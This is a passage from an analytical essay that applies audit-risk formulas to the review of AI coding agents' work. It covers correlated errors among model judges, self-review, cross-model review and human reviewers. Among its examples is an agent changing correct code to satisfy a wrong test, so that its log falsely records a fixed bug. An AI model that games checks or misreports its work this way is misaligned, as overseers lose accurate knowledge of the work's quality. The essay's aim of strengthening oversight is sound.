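A more recent paper, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), suggests that much of a judge's apparent bias toward its own answers comes from uncertainty. When a model has answered a hard question wrongly, its judgments of any answers to that question are likely to be uncertain, whoever wrote them. The paper reproduced four well-known studies and compared the results with judgments in which none of the answers was the judge's own. Uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the measured preference, and half of the experiments that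 had reported a preference lost statistical significance, though some bias remained.

This makes self-preference a weak reason to expect that a model will be lenient with its own code. There is stronger evidence that a model judges its code less accurately in the conversation where it wrote it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for reported problems in real software projects and then rate each patch from 0 to 10 for correctness. When the model saw its patch in a new context, as something a user had sent, it rated a patch that passed the project's tests higher than one that failed them in about 99 of 100 comparisons. This fell to about 92 when the model rated the patch in its next reply after writing it, and to 89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply.

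The ratings rose mainly for incorrect patches, which are the ones a check needs to catch. Telling a model that it had written something was not enough to raise its ratings. So a model may judge work much better in a fresh context than right after finishing it, even though its training is the same. These figures don't give a miss rate, because that depends on the rating a team requires before accepting a patch.

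### Why a shared wrong answer is different from a missed error

Most of the evidence from leaderboards concerns models that answer questions, whereas a reviewer checks work that is already done. It may find a flaw without being able to produce the right answer itself, just as checking a finished Sudoku for repeated digits is easier than filling in the grid. A reviewer can also do worse than its own answers would suggest, if it accepts a plausible explanation for a mistake it would not have made itself.

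The 60 percent figure also applies only when both models are wrong. Suppose a second model fails on half of the questions the first got wrong, and picks the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases. A team that compared the two answers would miss 30 percent of the first model's errors. If the second model failed on every question the first got wrong, the team would miss 60 percent. Kim and colleagues report a high rate of agreement, but to estimate how many errors it would miss, a team would also need to know how often the second model fails when the first has failed.

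Some studies measure mistakes in judging directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them (5.1 percent). If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

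9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

*SynthAVE* (2026) applied the same formula to 21 judges that checked product data for online shops, and found them equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between two judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors.

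To see what a different family gains, suppose that two judges are each wrong 25 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 6.25 percent of items. The covariance adds the correlation times 0.25 × 0.75. With the *SynthAVE* correlations, two judges from one family would both be wrong on 16.2 percent of items, and two from different families on 12.6 percent. Changing families removes about a third of the excess, but the product of the error rates is still only half the true figure. (The correlations count wrongly rejected work as well as wrongly accepted work, so they can't go straight into the audit formula.)

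### Experiments on review itself

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on work with known errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each in separate sessions. The reviewers included Claude in the session that had produced the work, Claude in a new session, and GPT-5.4. The table compares reviewers who saw only the finished work.

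| Reviews | Planted errors found, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| One by Claude in a new session | 56 (37.3%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 (42.7%) |
| Two by Claude in new sessions | 64 (42.7%) |
| One by each model | 85 (56.7%) |

One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found significantly more errors than two by Claude, but that may be because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces of work where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and one by each model found 82, which is not a significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another provider, found 20 percent of the errors on average when it had both the work and the original request, compared with 28 percent for Claude in the original session.

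The two models' misses were not independent. In the run shown, Claude missed 62.7 percent of the errors and GPT-5.4 missed 57.3 percent. If their misses were independent, multiplying those rates gives the share that both would miss, 35.9 percent. Both actually missed 65 of the 150 errors, or 43.3 percent, so the product is about a sixth too low. This gap is much smaller than in the invented example, but it could not have been very large because both models missed so many errors.

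A new session made little difference in this experiment. Claude found 27 percent of the errors on average in a new session and 28 percent in the original one. This seems to conflict with Konstantinou and colleagues' finding that tests from a fresh context caught more faults. One possible reason is that the errors in Song's experiment were added to finished work. The original conversation contained no misreading that would have made them look right, so they were probably not shared errors like those in the billing example.

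The data also have serious problems. Song could not check the records of Claude's reviews against Claude's raw output. Claude found between 29 and 56 errors in a new session, depending on the run, and the table uses the run with 56. A program matched the findings to the planted errors partly by comparing words with an answer key in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in that run were in English, which may have made Claude look worse than it was.

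*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that the models had made themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 medium and hard competition problems, then reviewed their own drafts and each other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run the code. It returned the program either unchanged or revised. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests.

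| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty drafts still faulty after review | Correct drafts that the review broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Codex | 12 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Codex | Claude | 7 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 7 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 7 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Codex repaired 21 of its own 33 faulty drafts, which raised its share of correct programs from 71.6 to 84.5 percent. This is good evidence that a model can sometimes fix its own mistakes without outside help. Codex may not have detected the mistakes, though, because a reviewer that ignored the draft and solved the problem again would also get some of these tasks right.

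Claude repaired more of Codex's faulty drafts, but the two models probably find some of the same problems hard. Claude failed on 8.6 percent of all tasks when it wrote the programs itself, but it failed to repair 21 percent of Codex's faulty drafts. Each reviewer repaired only three of Claude's ten faulty drafts. Ten drafts are too few for a reliable rate, but Haeri and Ghelichi saw something similar when tests missed most of their strongest programmer's errors.

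The last column matters because the audit risk formula leaves out errors that a reviewer introduces. When Codex reviewed Claude's work, 10 of Claude's 116 drafts were faulty and Codex left 7 of those unrepaired, so the formula gives a final error rate of 10/116 × 7/10, or 6 percent. The actual rate was 17 percent, because Codex also broke 13 correct programs. The formula fits a reviewer who only accepts or rejects work, so it can be badly wrong when the reviewer rewrites it.

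### When checking is easier than producing

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared self-checking with checking by other models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, which covered 37 models and nine sets of problems. They measured the gain from a check as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In audit terms, this is the original probability of error minus the posterior risk after a pass.

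Checking by a model from another family produced the largest gains, and self-checking the smallest. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from another family. The gain also fell as the two models' answers became more alike. Checking helped most on mathematical and logical problems, although self-checking helped little on any of the nine sets.

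A separate self-check may add little because the model has already checked its work while solving the problem, not because it is biased towards its own answers. Lu and colleagues found such checks, marked by phrases such as "let me check", in 96 percent of Qwen3 models' answers, compared with 1 or 2 percent for two older families. If this is why the self-check adds so little, the effect of the earlier check is already part of the model's inherent risk, and a team should not count it again in control risk.

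Self-checking can be especially uninformative in fields where a model can't easily test an answer. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a mistaken check were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. A model that accepts nearly every answer would produce such a figure, and its approval would be weak evidence that an answer was right.

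Even for code, a reviewer needs to know what the code should do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted single bugs in small Python functions and asked models to find them. Claude caught all five textbook bugs every time, such as an error in the rule for leap years. Other functions broke a convention of their field, such as by dividing an annual insurance premium by 365 days even in a leap year. Reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of these bugs, depending on the field and the model. Five functions per experiment are too few to establish a general rate, but the result agrees with Haeri and Ghelichi's finding that tests written without the full rules caught far fewer bugs.

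### What the agent's report does to a human reviewer

In the invented example, the engineer missed 53 percent of the errors that reached her, partly because she relied on the agent's account of the task. There appears to be no controlled experiment that measures the size of this effect by having people review an agent's code with and without the agent's explanation of it.

The closest evidence is an experiment by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They asked 29 developers to each review three small Java or Python programs with planted problems: one without help, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had prepared this last review themselves but presented it as automatic. The developers completed 72 reviews.

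When developers started from a review, they mostly looked where it pointed, whereas without one they commented on a much wider variety of places in the code. On average, they kept 89 percent of the problems GPT-4 had reported. Its reviews increased the number of minor problems they found but not the number of serious ones, and did not save time or make the developers more confident.

An agent's summary could direct a reviewer's attention in the same way. If it describes the date calculation as finished and tested, the engineer may concentrate on other parts of the change. Two engineers who read the same summary may also overlook the same lines, so a second human reviewer would help less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. Both points are inferences, because the participants in this experiment read a critique of the code, which points out problems, while an agent's summary more often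 gives reasons to think there are none.

Other experiments varied what reviewers knew about who wrote the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a change labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. In a smaller study by Tang and colleagues, 28 students put more effort into some kinds of checking when they knew that a language model had written the code. So the complexity of the code can matter more than a warning about its source, and an agent is also likely to make mistakes in complex code.

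Reviewers say they are more careful with AI-written work. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests, which are changes to a program submitted for review. Sixty-one percent said they required more evidence for an AI's pull request than for a person's. If they still had doubts, 44 percent would block an AI's change, compared with 19 percent for a person's. With AI changes, they also said they relied less on test coverage and more on working through critical cases themselves, which is sensible if the agent wrote the tests.

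These are descriptions of what people think they do. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) notes that there is little evidence on how reviewers turn such concerns into decisions, and records of actual reviews are mixed. Across 300 open-source projects, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that people exchanged 11.8 percent more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 level on pull requests that used AI, and to 46 percent on other pull requests. Reviewers may have become less thorough, or the code may have become longer without containing more to comment on.

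### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that less human review need not cause obvious damage. The study followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer, and the company reached it about ten months later. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90 percent of pull requests.

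Over the period, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before.

If people catch errors that automated reviewers miss, we would expect more faulty code to get through as fewer changes receive human review. Suppose a human reviewer misses 25 percent of the errors in the changes she reads, and errors are equally common in the changes no person reads. Human review would then have missed 33 percent of all errors at the start of the period (0.11 + 0.89 × 0.25) and 49 percent at the end (0.32 + 0.68 × 0.25). The 25 percent is invented, and the company may have exempted its safest changes from human review, which would make the increase smaller.

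Yet the proportion of the company's pull requests that were reverts, which cancel an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next one or two weeks. Reviewers still scrutinized AI-written changes, which received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from first review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and better models and automated reviewers may have made up for the lost human attention.

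But a revert requires someone to notice the error. If the late-fee code charges customers who pay on day 30, the company may not hear about it for months, and an engineer may then correct the comparison in an ordinary bug fix without reverting the whole change. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. They also point out that the AI label may be applied more often to safer changes, and that growth in total pull requests lowers the share that are reverts.

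The revert rate can stay the same while the share of faulty changes doubles. If a company merges 1,000 changes a month, 20 of them contain a material error, and people notice and revert half of those, the revert rate is 1 percent. Suppose the company later merges 2,000 changes a month and 80 are faulty, but people have less time to look and notice only a quarter. They revert 20, which is still 1 percent, but hidden errors have risen from 10 to 60 a month.

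He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, each developer produced 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Some of the extra fixes may have repaired old problems that nobody previously had time for, and others may have repaired errors in the new AI-written code. The researchers had no issue-tracker records that could distinguish the two.

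## Estimating the combined risk and reducing the dependence

A team can estimate how much faulty work it accepts without first working out how its checks depend on each other. It draws a random sample of accepted tasks, reviews them again by a separate method, and counts the material errors that the original checks missed. If the agent's tests and the engineer tend to miss the same errors, the count already reflects this, much as Kinney's joint assessment reflects the link between inherent and control risk.

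### Counting the errors that survive

Suppose a team rechecks 400 accepted tasks and finds a material error in 6 of them. It estimates the posterior risk as 6/400, or 1.5 percent. If the team accepts only 90 percent of tasks and abandons the others, the audit risk, as a share of all tasks, is 0.90 × 0.015 = 0.0135, or 1.35 percent. If the agent instead repairs rejected work until the team accepts it, the two risks are the same.

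The recheck misses errors too. If it finds only 60 percent of those that survived the earlier checks, the posterior risk is really 2.5 percent. A recheck that resembles the earlier checks may find a much smaller share, because every surviving error has already got past them. For the billing code, the second reviewer should start from the contract and the fees that customers paid, without using the agent's tests or summary.

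Someone also has to confirm each finding, because false alarms can outnumber real errors when real errors are rare. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on scientific papers with planted errors. On the astrophysics papers, a prompt that listed the kinds of error to look for raised GPT-5.5's detection rate from 60.5 to 68.9 percent, but it also raised the false-positive rate on copies without planted errors from 8.7 to 17.1 percent.

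A recheck that finds no errors only puts an upper limit on the plausible error rate. If a share p of accepted tasks is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen tasks are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper 95 percent bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With zero errors in 60 tasks, the error rate could still be as high as about 5 percent at that confidence level.

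Auditors know this result from an example in the American standards, which pairs a tolerable rate of 5 percent and a risk of 5 percent with a sample of 60. Kinney explained that the standard-setters chose the example to show that 5 or 10 items would be far too few, even if none of them departed from the control. Leslie complained that auditors everywhere had made 60 a standard sample size, but Kinney replied that it was only an example.

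A team needs about 300 tasks without an error to show that its error rate is below 1 percent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 percent. Even a team whose true rate is 0.5 percent, half the first limit, will usually fail the 300-task test, because a sample of that size will be free of errors only 22 percent of the time. A single error raises the upper bound on the rate to about 1.6 percent. These bounds assume that the recheck finds every error in the sample. If it finds only half of them, the bound for a sample with no detected errors doubles from 3/n to 6/n, where n is the number of tasks sampled.

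Since rechecking is expensive, a team may prefer to review the work that looks most suspicious. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give an exact formula for the error rate in the answers that nobody reviews:

residual risk = error rate × (1 − share of errors selected) / (1 − share of answers reviewed)

If 4 percent of answers are wrong and the team reviews the 10 percent that look worst, which contain half of the errors, the residual risk among the unreviewed answers is 0.04 × 0.5 / 0.9, or 2.2 percent. Reviewing the same number at random would leave it at 4 percent.

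Gulati and Wunder ranked models' answers to mathematical problems with a classifier that read the models' internal activations. When 5 percent of the answers could be reviewed, the classifier selected between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the models' own judgments did. But it became less accurate when they trained it on one set of problems and used it on another. A team would have to validate such a score on a random sample of its own tasks. It would also need the random sample to estimate the overall error rate, which it can't do from the suspicious cases alone.

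### Testing the check on the agent's own mistakes

To decide how far it can rely on the agent's tests, a team needs to know how often they miss errors the agent actually makes. The team has to save each draft before the agent tests it, establish separately which drafts are faulty, and then calculate the share of faulty drafts that pass the tests. It can't get this rate from users' bug reports, because they include only errors that got past the tests. It also can't tell from a count of surviving errors which check let them through.

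With an inherent risk of 20 percent, about 100 of 500 drafts would be faulty. If the tests missed 35 or 36 of these, the 95 percent interval for their miss rate would run from roughly 26 to 45 percent. That interval is too wide for precise calculations, but it would rule out a control risk of 10 percent.

The agent's own record of the bugs it caught is a poor substitute. Kinney warned that employees in a badly controlled company may document "phony" catches of errors that were not really errors. An agent can produce such a record without intending to deceive. If a test fails because its expected result is wrong, and the agent changes correct code to make it pass, the log will still list a bug as found and fixed.

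Planting errors is much easier, since the team knows what there is to find. But a planted error usually contradicts its surroundings. If someone changes 30 days to 31 in one line of the billing code, the comments and the other tests will still have the right number. When the agent itself misreads the contract, the same mistake appears in the code, the comments, the tests and the summary, so nothing in the agent's work looks out of place.

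*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes measuring the difference by dividing a check's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on independently planted flaws. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the check is especially bad at catching this builder's mistakes.

In the invented example, the agent's check misses 10 percent of ordinary errors, the kind a team would probably plant, and 35.5 percent of the agent's real errors, a ratio of 3.55. The reviewer misses 25 percent of ordinary errors and 53 percent of the errors that reach her, a ratio of about 2.1. The first estimate was too low by the product of these two ratios, a factor of seven and a half.

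The result also depends on how blatant the planted errors are. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors at three levels of severity. In the astrophysics papers, the ten reviewers that found more than a handful of errors caught, on average, 54 percent of the subtle numerical errors and 72 percent of the blatant ones. For misrepresented citations, the figures were 9 and 24 percent. The researchers caution that their planted errors may not match natural ones. If a team plants errors that are harder to catch than the agent's real ones, its check will look worse than it is.

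### What overlap between reviewers can reveal

When two people check the same work separately, the number of errors both find can be used to estimate how many both missed. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) describes the standard formula, which the mathematician George Pólya suggested in 1975. If one proofreader finds *a* errors, another finds *b*, and *c* errors appear on both lists, the total number of errors, including those neither found, is about *ab/c*.

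Suppose the reviewers find 40 and 30 errors, with 24 in common. The first reviewer found 24 of the second reviewer's 30 errors, or 80 percent. If she also found 80 percent of all the errors, the total is 40/0.8 = 50. Together they have found 46 different errors, so 4 should remain.

If the work also contains 50 errors that neither reviewer can see, perhaps because both read the same misleading summary, the counts are still 40, 30 and 24, and the formula still gives 50. But there are now 100 errors, and 54 remain undetected instead of 4. Pólya's formula multiplies the two detection rates to predict how often both reviewers find an error, so it has the same weakness as the audit risk formula. Across all 100 errors, the detection rates are 40 and 30 percent, so independent reviewers would be expected to have only 12 errors in common. The other 12 come from the covariance between their detections,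 and this extra overlap makes the work look more thoroughly checked than it is.

*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared estimates of this kind with data from actual inspections and found the same problem. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the models was accurate enough, and they substantially underestimated the number of defects. Adding inspectors can help with errors that some people see and others miss, but not with a rule that is missing from the document they all read.

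Overlap is more informative when all the errors are known in advance. Zubeldia and colleagues could compare which of their 177 planted errors in the astrophysics papers each reviewer caught. Their own system, Skepthical, caught 70.6 percent, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code caught 61.0 percent with similar instructions. The correlation between their detections was 0.27. By the covariance formula, about 17 percent of the errors would be missed by both systems, compared with 11 percent if their detections were independent.

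For citations and numerical errors the correlation was only about 0.04. Skepthical had to retrieve and read the cited papers, while Claude Code wrote programs to check the numbers. Both systems used the model Claude Opus 4.7 for at least part of their work, so two reviewers can have something in common and still miss different errors if they use different evidence. (This result comes from planted errors, so it may not hold for mistakes the models make themselves.)

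A team can therefore take a small overlap as a warning that many errors remain, but a large overlap is weak reassurance because both reviewers may just be catching the same easy errors.

### Choosing a model

Once a team has some measurements, it still has to decide how to combine them. The table compares five possible models.

| Model | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain product | Inherent risk and an average miss rate for each check | Too low if the checks tend to miss the same errors |
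| Control risk at maximum | Inherent risk and the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's real errors | Usually too high, because it treats the agent's tests as worthless |
| Shared-error fraction | The share of errors that every check will miss, plus miss rates for the others | Too high if the checks catch some shared errors, too low if the share is underestimated |
| Bayesian network | A diagram of causes and a probability for each combination of them | Wrong if the diagram leaves out a common cause |
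| Belief functions | A diagram of the evidence and a judgment of how strong each item is | Wrong if the diagram treats one source as several |

Setting control risk at maximum means putting CR = 1 in the formula. In the invented example, this again gives the ceiling of 0.071, well above the actual 0.0377. The result does not understate the risk as long as 35.5 percent is the reviewer's true miss rate on the agent's errors when she has its report in front of her. If the rate was instead measured on planted errors, the result could still be too low.

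Auditors may not set control risk at the maximum simply to save effort. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *5 missteps to avoid when evaluating internal controls* (2019), they must first examine how the client designed its controls and whether it put them in place. To set control risk lower, they must also test whether the controls work. Reading an agent's tests to see whether one covers day 30 is like examining the design of controls. Only running the tests on drafts known to be faulty shows how well they work.

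The shared-error fraction is another form of the beta factor. A team can estimate it by classifying past errors by cause, which is easier than measuring a separate miss rate for every kind of error. The estimate relies on errors that somebody eventually found, and these may underrepresent misread requirements.

A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect. The invented example is already a small Bayesian network, in which the kind of error affects whether the agent's check and the reviewer catch it. The team could add another cause, such as whether the reviewer reads the agent's report first. Suppose she reads it first for half of the tasks and misses only 25 percent of shared errors in the other half. Her average miss rate on shared errors is then 42.5 percent, and the risk falls from 0.0377 to 0.0277.

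Each new cause requires more probabilities, many of them for rare combinations. Kinney pointed out that a full Bayesian treatment should also allow for the auditor's own mistakes about the risks. For example, an auditor might put the risk that the controls miss an error at 0.30 when it is really 0.50. With that mistake alone, the true risk would be two-thirds higher than her estimate.

With belief functions, missing evidence that code is correct doesn't count as evidence of an error. If a test supports the claim that the code is correct to a degree of 0.6, the other 0.4 is uncommitted. The plausibility of an error is the degree to which the evidence has not ruled it out, so before any check an error may be fully plausible even though nobody has evidence of one. Srivastava and Mock explain in *Audit Risk Formula with Mixed Evidence* that the factors in the audit risk formula can be read as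 plausibilities, on the account Srivastava and Shafer gave in 1992.

This interpretation doesn't make the checks independent. If a test gives 0.6 support and a review gives 0.75, the usual rule for combining separate items still multiplies the unsupported portions, leaving an error plausible to a degree of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. *The Belief-Function Approach to Aggregating Audit Evidence* (Srivastava, 1995) lists four other assumptions behind the 1992 formulas: the evidence forms a tree, all of it is favourable, every variable has just two possible values, and an account is sound only if every claim about it is true. Srivastava and Mock later allowed for unfavourable evidence and for connections between accounts.

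Srivastava replaced the tree with a network, in which one item of evidence can bear on several claims. In his example, a customer's letter confirming a debt gives 0.9 support to the claim that the debt exists and 0.9 to the claim that its value is right. An auditor who treats these as independent would calculate the support for both claims together as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Because both come from the same letter, Srivastava's method gives 0.9.

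Dependence increases the support here because the letter bears on two claims that both have to be true. It reduces the support when two checks bear on a single claim, a case that extends Srivastava's example. Suppose the agent's tests and its summary each give 0.9 support to the claim that the billing rule is right. The plausibility of an error would be only 0.01 if the two were independent, but it stays at 0.10 if both repeat the same reading of the contract. The network shows this common source only if the person who draws it knows about it.

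The small Bayesian network is probably the most useful model for a team that has classified some of the agent's past errors. It requires only a few numbers, and the team can compare its prediction with the errors found in a sample of accepted work. A plausibility is harder to test this way because it does not predict how often errors will occur. Without data on the agent's real errors, setting control risk at maximum is the safer choice.

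### How much review a target requires

The choice of control risk has a large effect on how good the human review has to be. Suppose the team wants an audit risk of 0.01 and has an inherent risk of 0.20. The formula DR = AR / (IR × CR) then gives these limits:

| Control risk | Errors that reach the reviewer in 10,000 tasks | Share she may miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, measured on ordinary errors | 200 | 0.50 |
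| 0.355, measured on the agent's real errors | 710 | about 0.14 |
| 1, no credit for self-written checks | 2,000 | 0.05 |

In each case, 100 errors may survive in 10,000 tasks. If the team plans with a control risk of 0.10 when the true figure is 0.355, and the reviewer misses half of the errors that reach her, 355 errors will survive.

The limit applies to the errors that got past the agent's checks. The reviewer misses 53 percent of those, so she doesn't meet even the most lenient limit, the 50 percent in the first row. A team that had measured her on planted bugs would know only that she misses 25 percent of ordinary errors, and could wrongly conclude that her miss rate is half what that limit allows.

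Giving the agent's checks no credit protects the team against a wrong control risk, but at a price. Suppose, for illustration, that every hour of review halves the number of errors missed. Reaching 0.14 would take about 2.8 hours per task, and reaching 0.05 would take about 4.3. The extra hour and a half would buy more safety than the team asked for. The agent's tests would still be running and catching 1,290 of the 2,000 errors, so the actual risk would be 0.20 × 0.355 × 0.05, or about a third of the target. (Real review gives diminishing returns, so the extra cost would probably be higher.)

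The team can also credit the tests only with catching ordinary errors. If it assumes they miss 10 percent of those and all shared errors, control risk is 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.37. The reviewer can then miss up to 13.5 percent of the remaining errors, almost the same limit as with the measured figure. This method works well if the team knows roughly how common shared errors are. If they made up half of the agent's errors instead of 30 percent, control risk would be 0.55 and the limit would fall to 9 percent.

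Which errors the reviewer looks for also matters. Of the 710 errors that reach her, 140 are ordinary and 570 are shared. If she misses 25 percent of the ordinary ones, 35 survive, and to keep the total at 100 she can miss only 65 of the shared ones, or 11 percent. She currently misses 60 percent of them. Even if she caught every ordinary error, she could miss no more than about 18 percent of the shared ones. Reading the code more carefully line by line won't lower her miss rate that far if she misunderstands what the contract requires.

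### Separating the sources of error

Companies have long tried to keep one person from both making an error and hiding it. AU Section 319, the older PCAOB standard, describes segregation of duties as assigning different people to authorise transactions, record them and look after the assets. Auditors also prefer evidence from outside the company. The PCAOB's standard on audit evidence treats information from a knowledgeable outside source as more reliable than internal information. Outside evidence is less reliable if someone could have altered it on the way, and the Journal of Accountancy's questions about a client's bank reconciliation include whether the bookkeeper receives the bank statements unopened.

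Dividing the work among several agents achieves less than dividing it among employees because the agents can share a source of error, like clerks trained from the same faulty manual. *Bounded Loops* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a check that is structurally separate from the work and one whose failures are uncorrelated with it. A team therefore has to decide which common cause of error to remove.

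| Measure | Shared cause it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written from the task description before the code | Expected results copied from faulty code | Misread or missing rules | Little extra work, but the agent must not change the expected results later |
| A fresh context | The influence of the earlier code and conversation | The same model's reading of the same words | Someone has to pass on any clarifications from the conversation |
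| A model from a different provider | Habits peculiar to one model | Mistakes common to many models, and missing rules | A second service, and possibly a weaker reviewer |
| Expected results from outside data or formal rules | The agent's own idea of the right answer | Errors in the source and cases it doesn't cover | Finding and maintaining the source |
| A person who reads the requirement before the agent's report | The influence of the agent's account | Wording that misleads people too | The reviewer's time |

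Writing the tests before the code takes the least effort of these. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, tests written from the description alone had the higher detection rate, 25 percent compared with 14 percent. But those tests were also written in a fresh context, so the experiment doesn't show how much the order alone contributes. If an agent writes both the tests and the code in one session, a misreading in the tests can carry over into the code, because the agent will write code that passes them.

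*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that a separate test-writing agent reduces the correlation only if it doesn't pick up the builder's interpretation from its code, rationale or tests. The paper leaves it to experiment whether this is enough or the second agent must also be a different model. In Song's results, a new session made almost no difference for planted errors, which suggests that the benefit of a new session depends on whether the conversation contained the mistake.

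The evidence for switching providers is mixed. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, as the leaderboard comparisons showed. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 programs from different combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Most never failed, but the failures that occurred were not independent. Using a different agent, model or language did not by itself produce different failures.

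A different model can also be a worse reviewer. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 percent of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9 percent. A team should measure a new reviewer's miss rate before adopting it for the sake of diversity.

Outside sources are the best-supported way to reduce the dependence, since they can correct a wrong idea that all the models share. Haeri and Ghelichi's test writer caught every faulty draft once it had the full list of rules. In astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 46.7 percent of the misrepresented citations by reading the cited papers, while no other system found more than 26.7 percent. In machine learning papers, Skepthical found 53.3 percent, while three systems that were not required to retrieve the cited papers found between 57.8 and 60 percent, apparently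 because the models already knew that literature well. Outside evidence may therefore be most valuable for rules a model is unlikely to know, such as those in a private contract.

Tools help only if the agent uses them well. With detailed instructions, Claude Code found 91.1 percent of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers, compared with 79.1 percent for the same model without tools. With only the one-sentence prompt, it found 42.2 percent, which was worse than the 55.8 percent the model found without tools. Skepthical's citation checker most often failed because it never selected the faulty claim for checking.

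Two checks can also appear to use separate evidence when they don't. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a project that processed satellite catalogues. Both of its verification paths imported the same table of constants, so they could never disagree about the meaning of a status code. Someone found the errors only by going back to the definitions that one of the catalogues publishes. Of 769 cases behind one finding, 640 paired an impact or landing in one catalogue with a code in the other for a transition, usually a docking or attachment.

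It therefore helps to record where each check got its expected result. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a proof by Bara that a system that receives only the checks' reports can't distinguish independent confirmation from several copies of the same evidence. Five approvals, for example, might come from five sources or from one sentence in the agent's summary.

Having a person read the requirement first uses human time, the scarcest resource, and there is little direct evidence that it helps. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that someone who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. Tufano's experiment gives this some support, because the developers mostly looked where an automated review pointed. For the billing task, the engineer could read the contract, write down whether a payment on day 30 is late, and only then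 open the agent's report. This takes a few minutes for one rule but much longer for a large change, so a team might reserve it for requirements where a misreading would have serious consequences.

No single measure has to do everything. In the invented example, even if reading the contract first made the engineer as good at catching shared errors as ordinary ones, the risk would still be 0.0178, above the target of 0.01. Suppose the team also took the tests' expected results from past invoices that the customer had agreed were correct, and the tests then missed 40 percent of shared errors instead of 95. The risk would be

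0.20 × (0.70 × 0.10 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.25) = 0.0095

This barely meets the target, but the team would struggle to prove it. With a true error rate so close to the limit, a sample of 300 accepted tasks would contain at least one error about 94 percent of the time.
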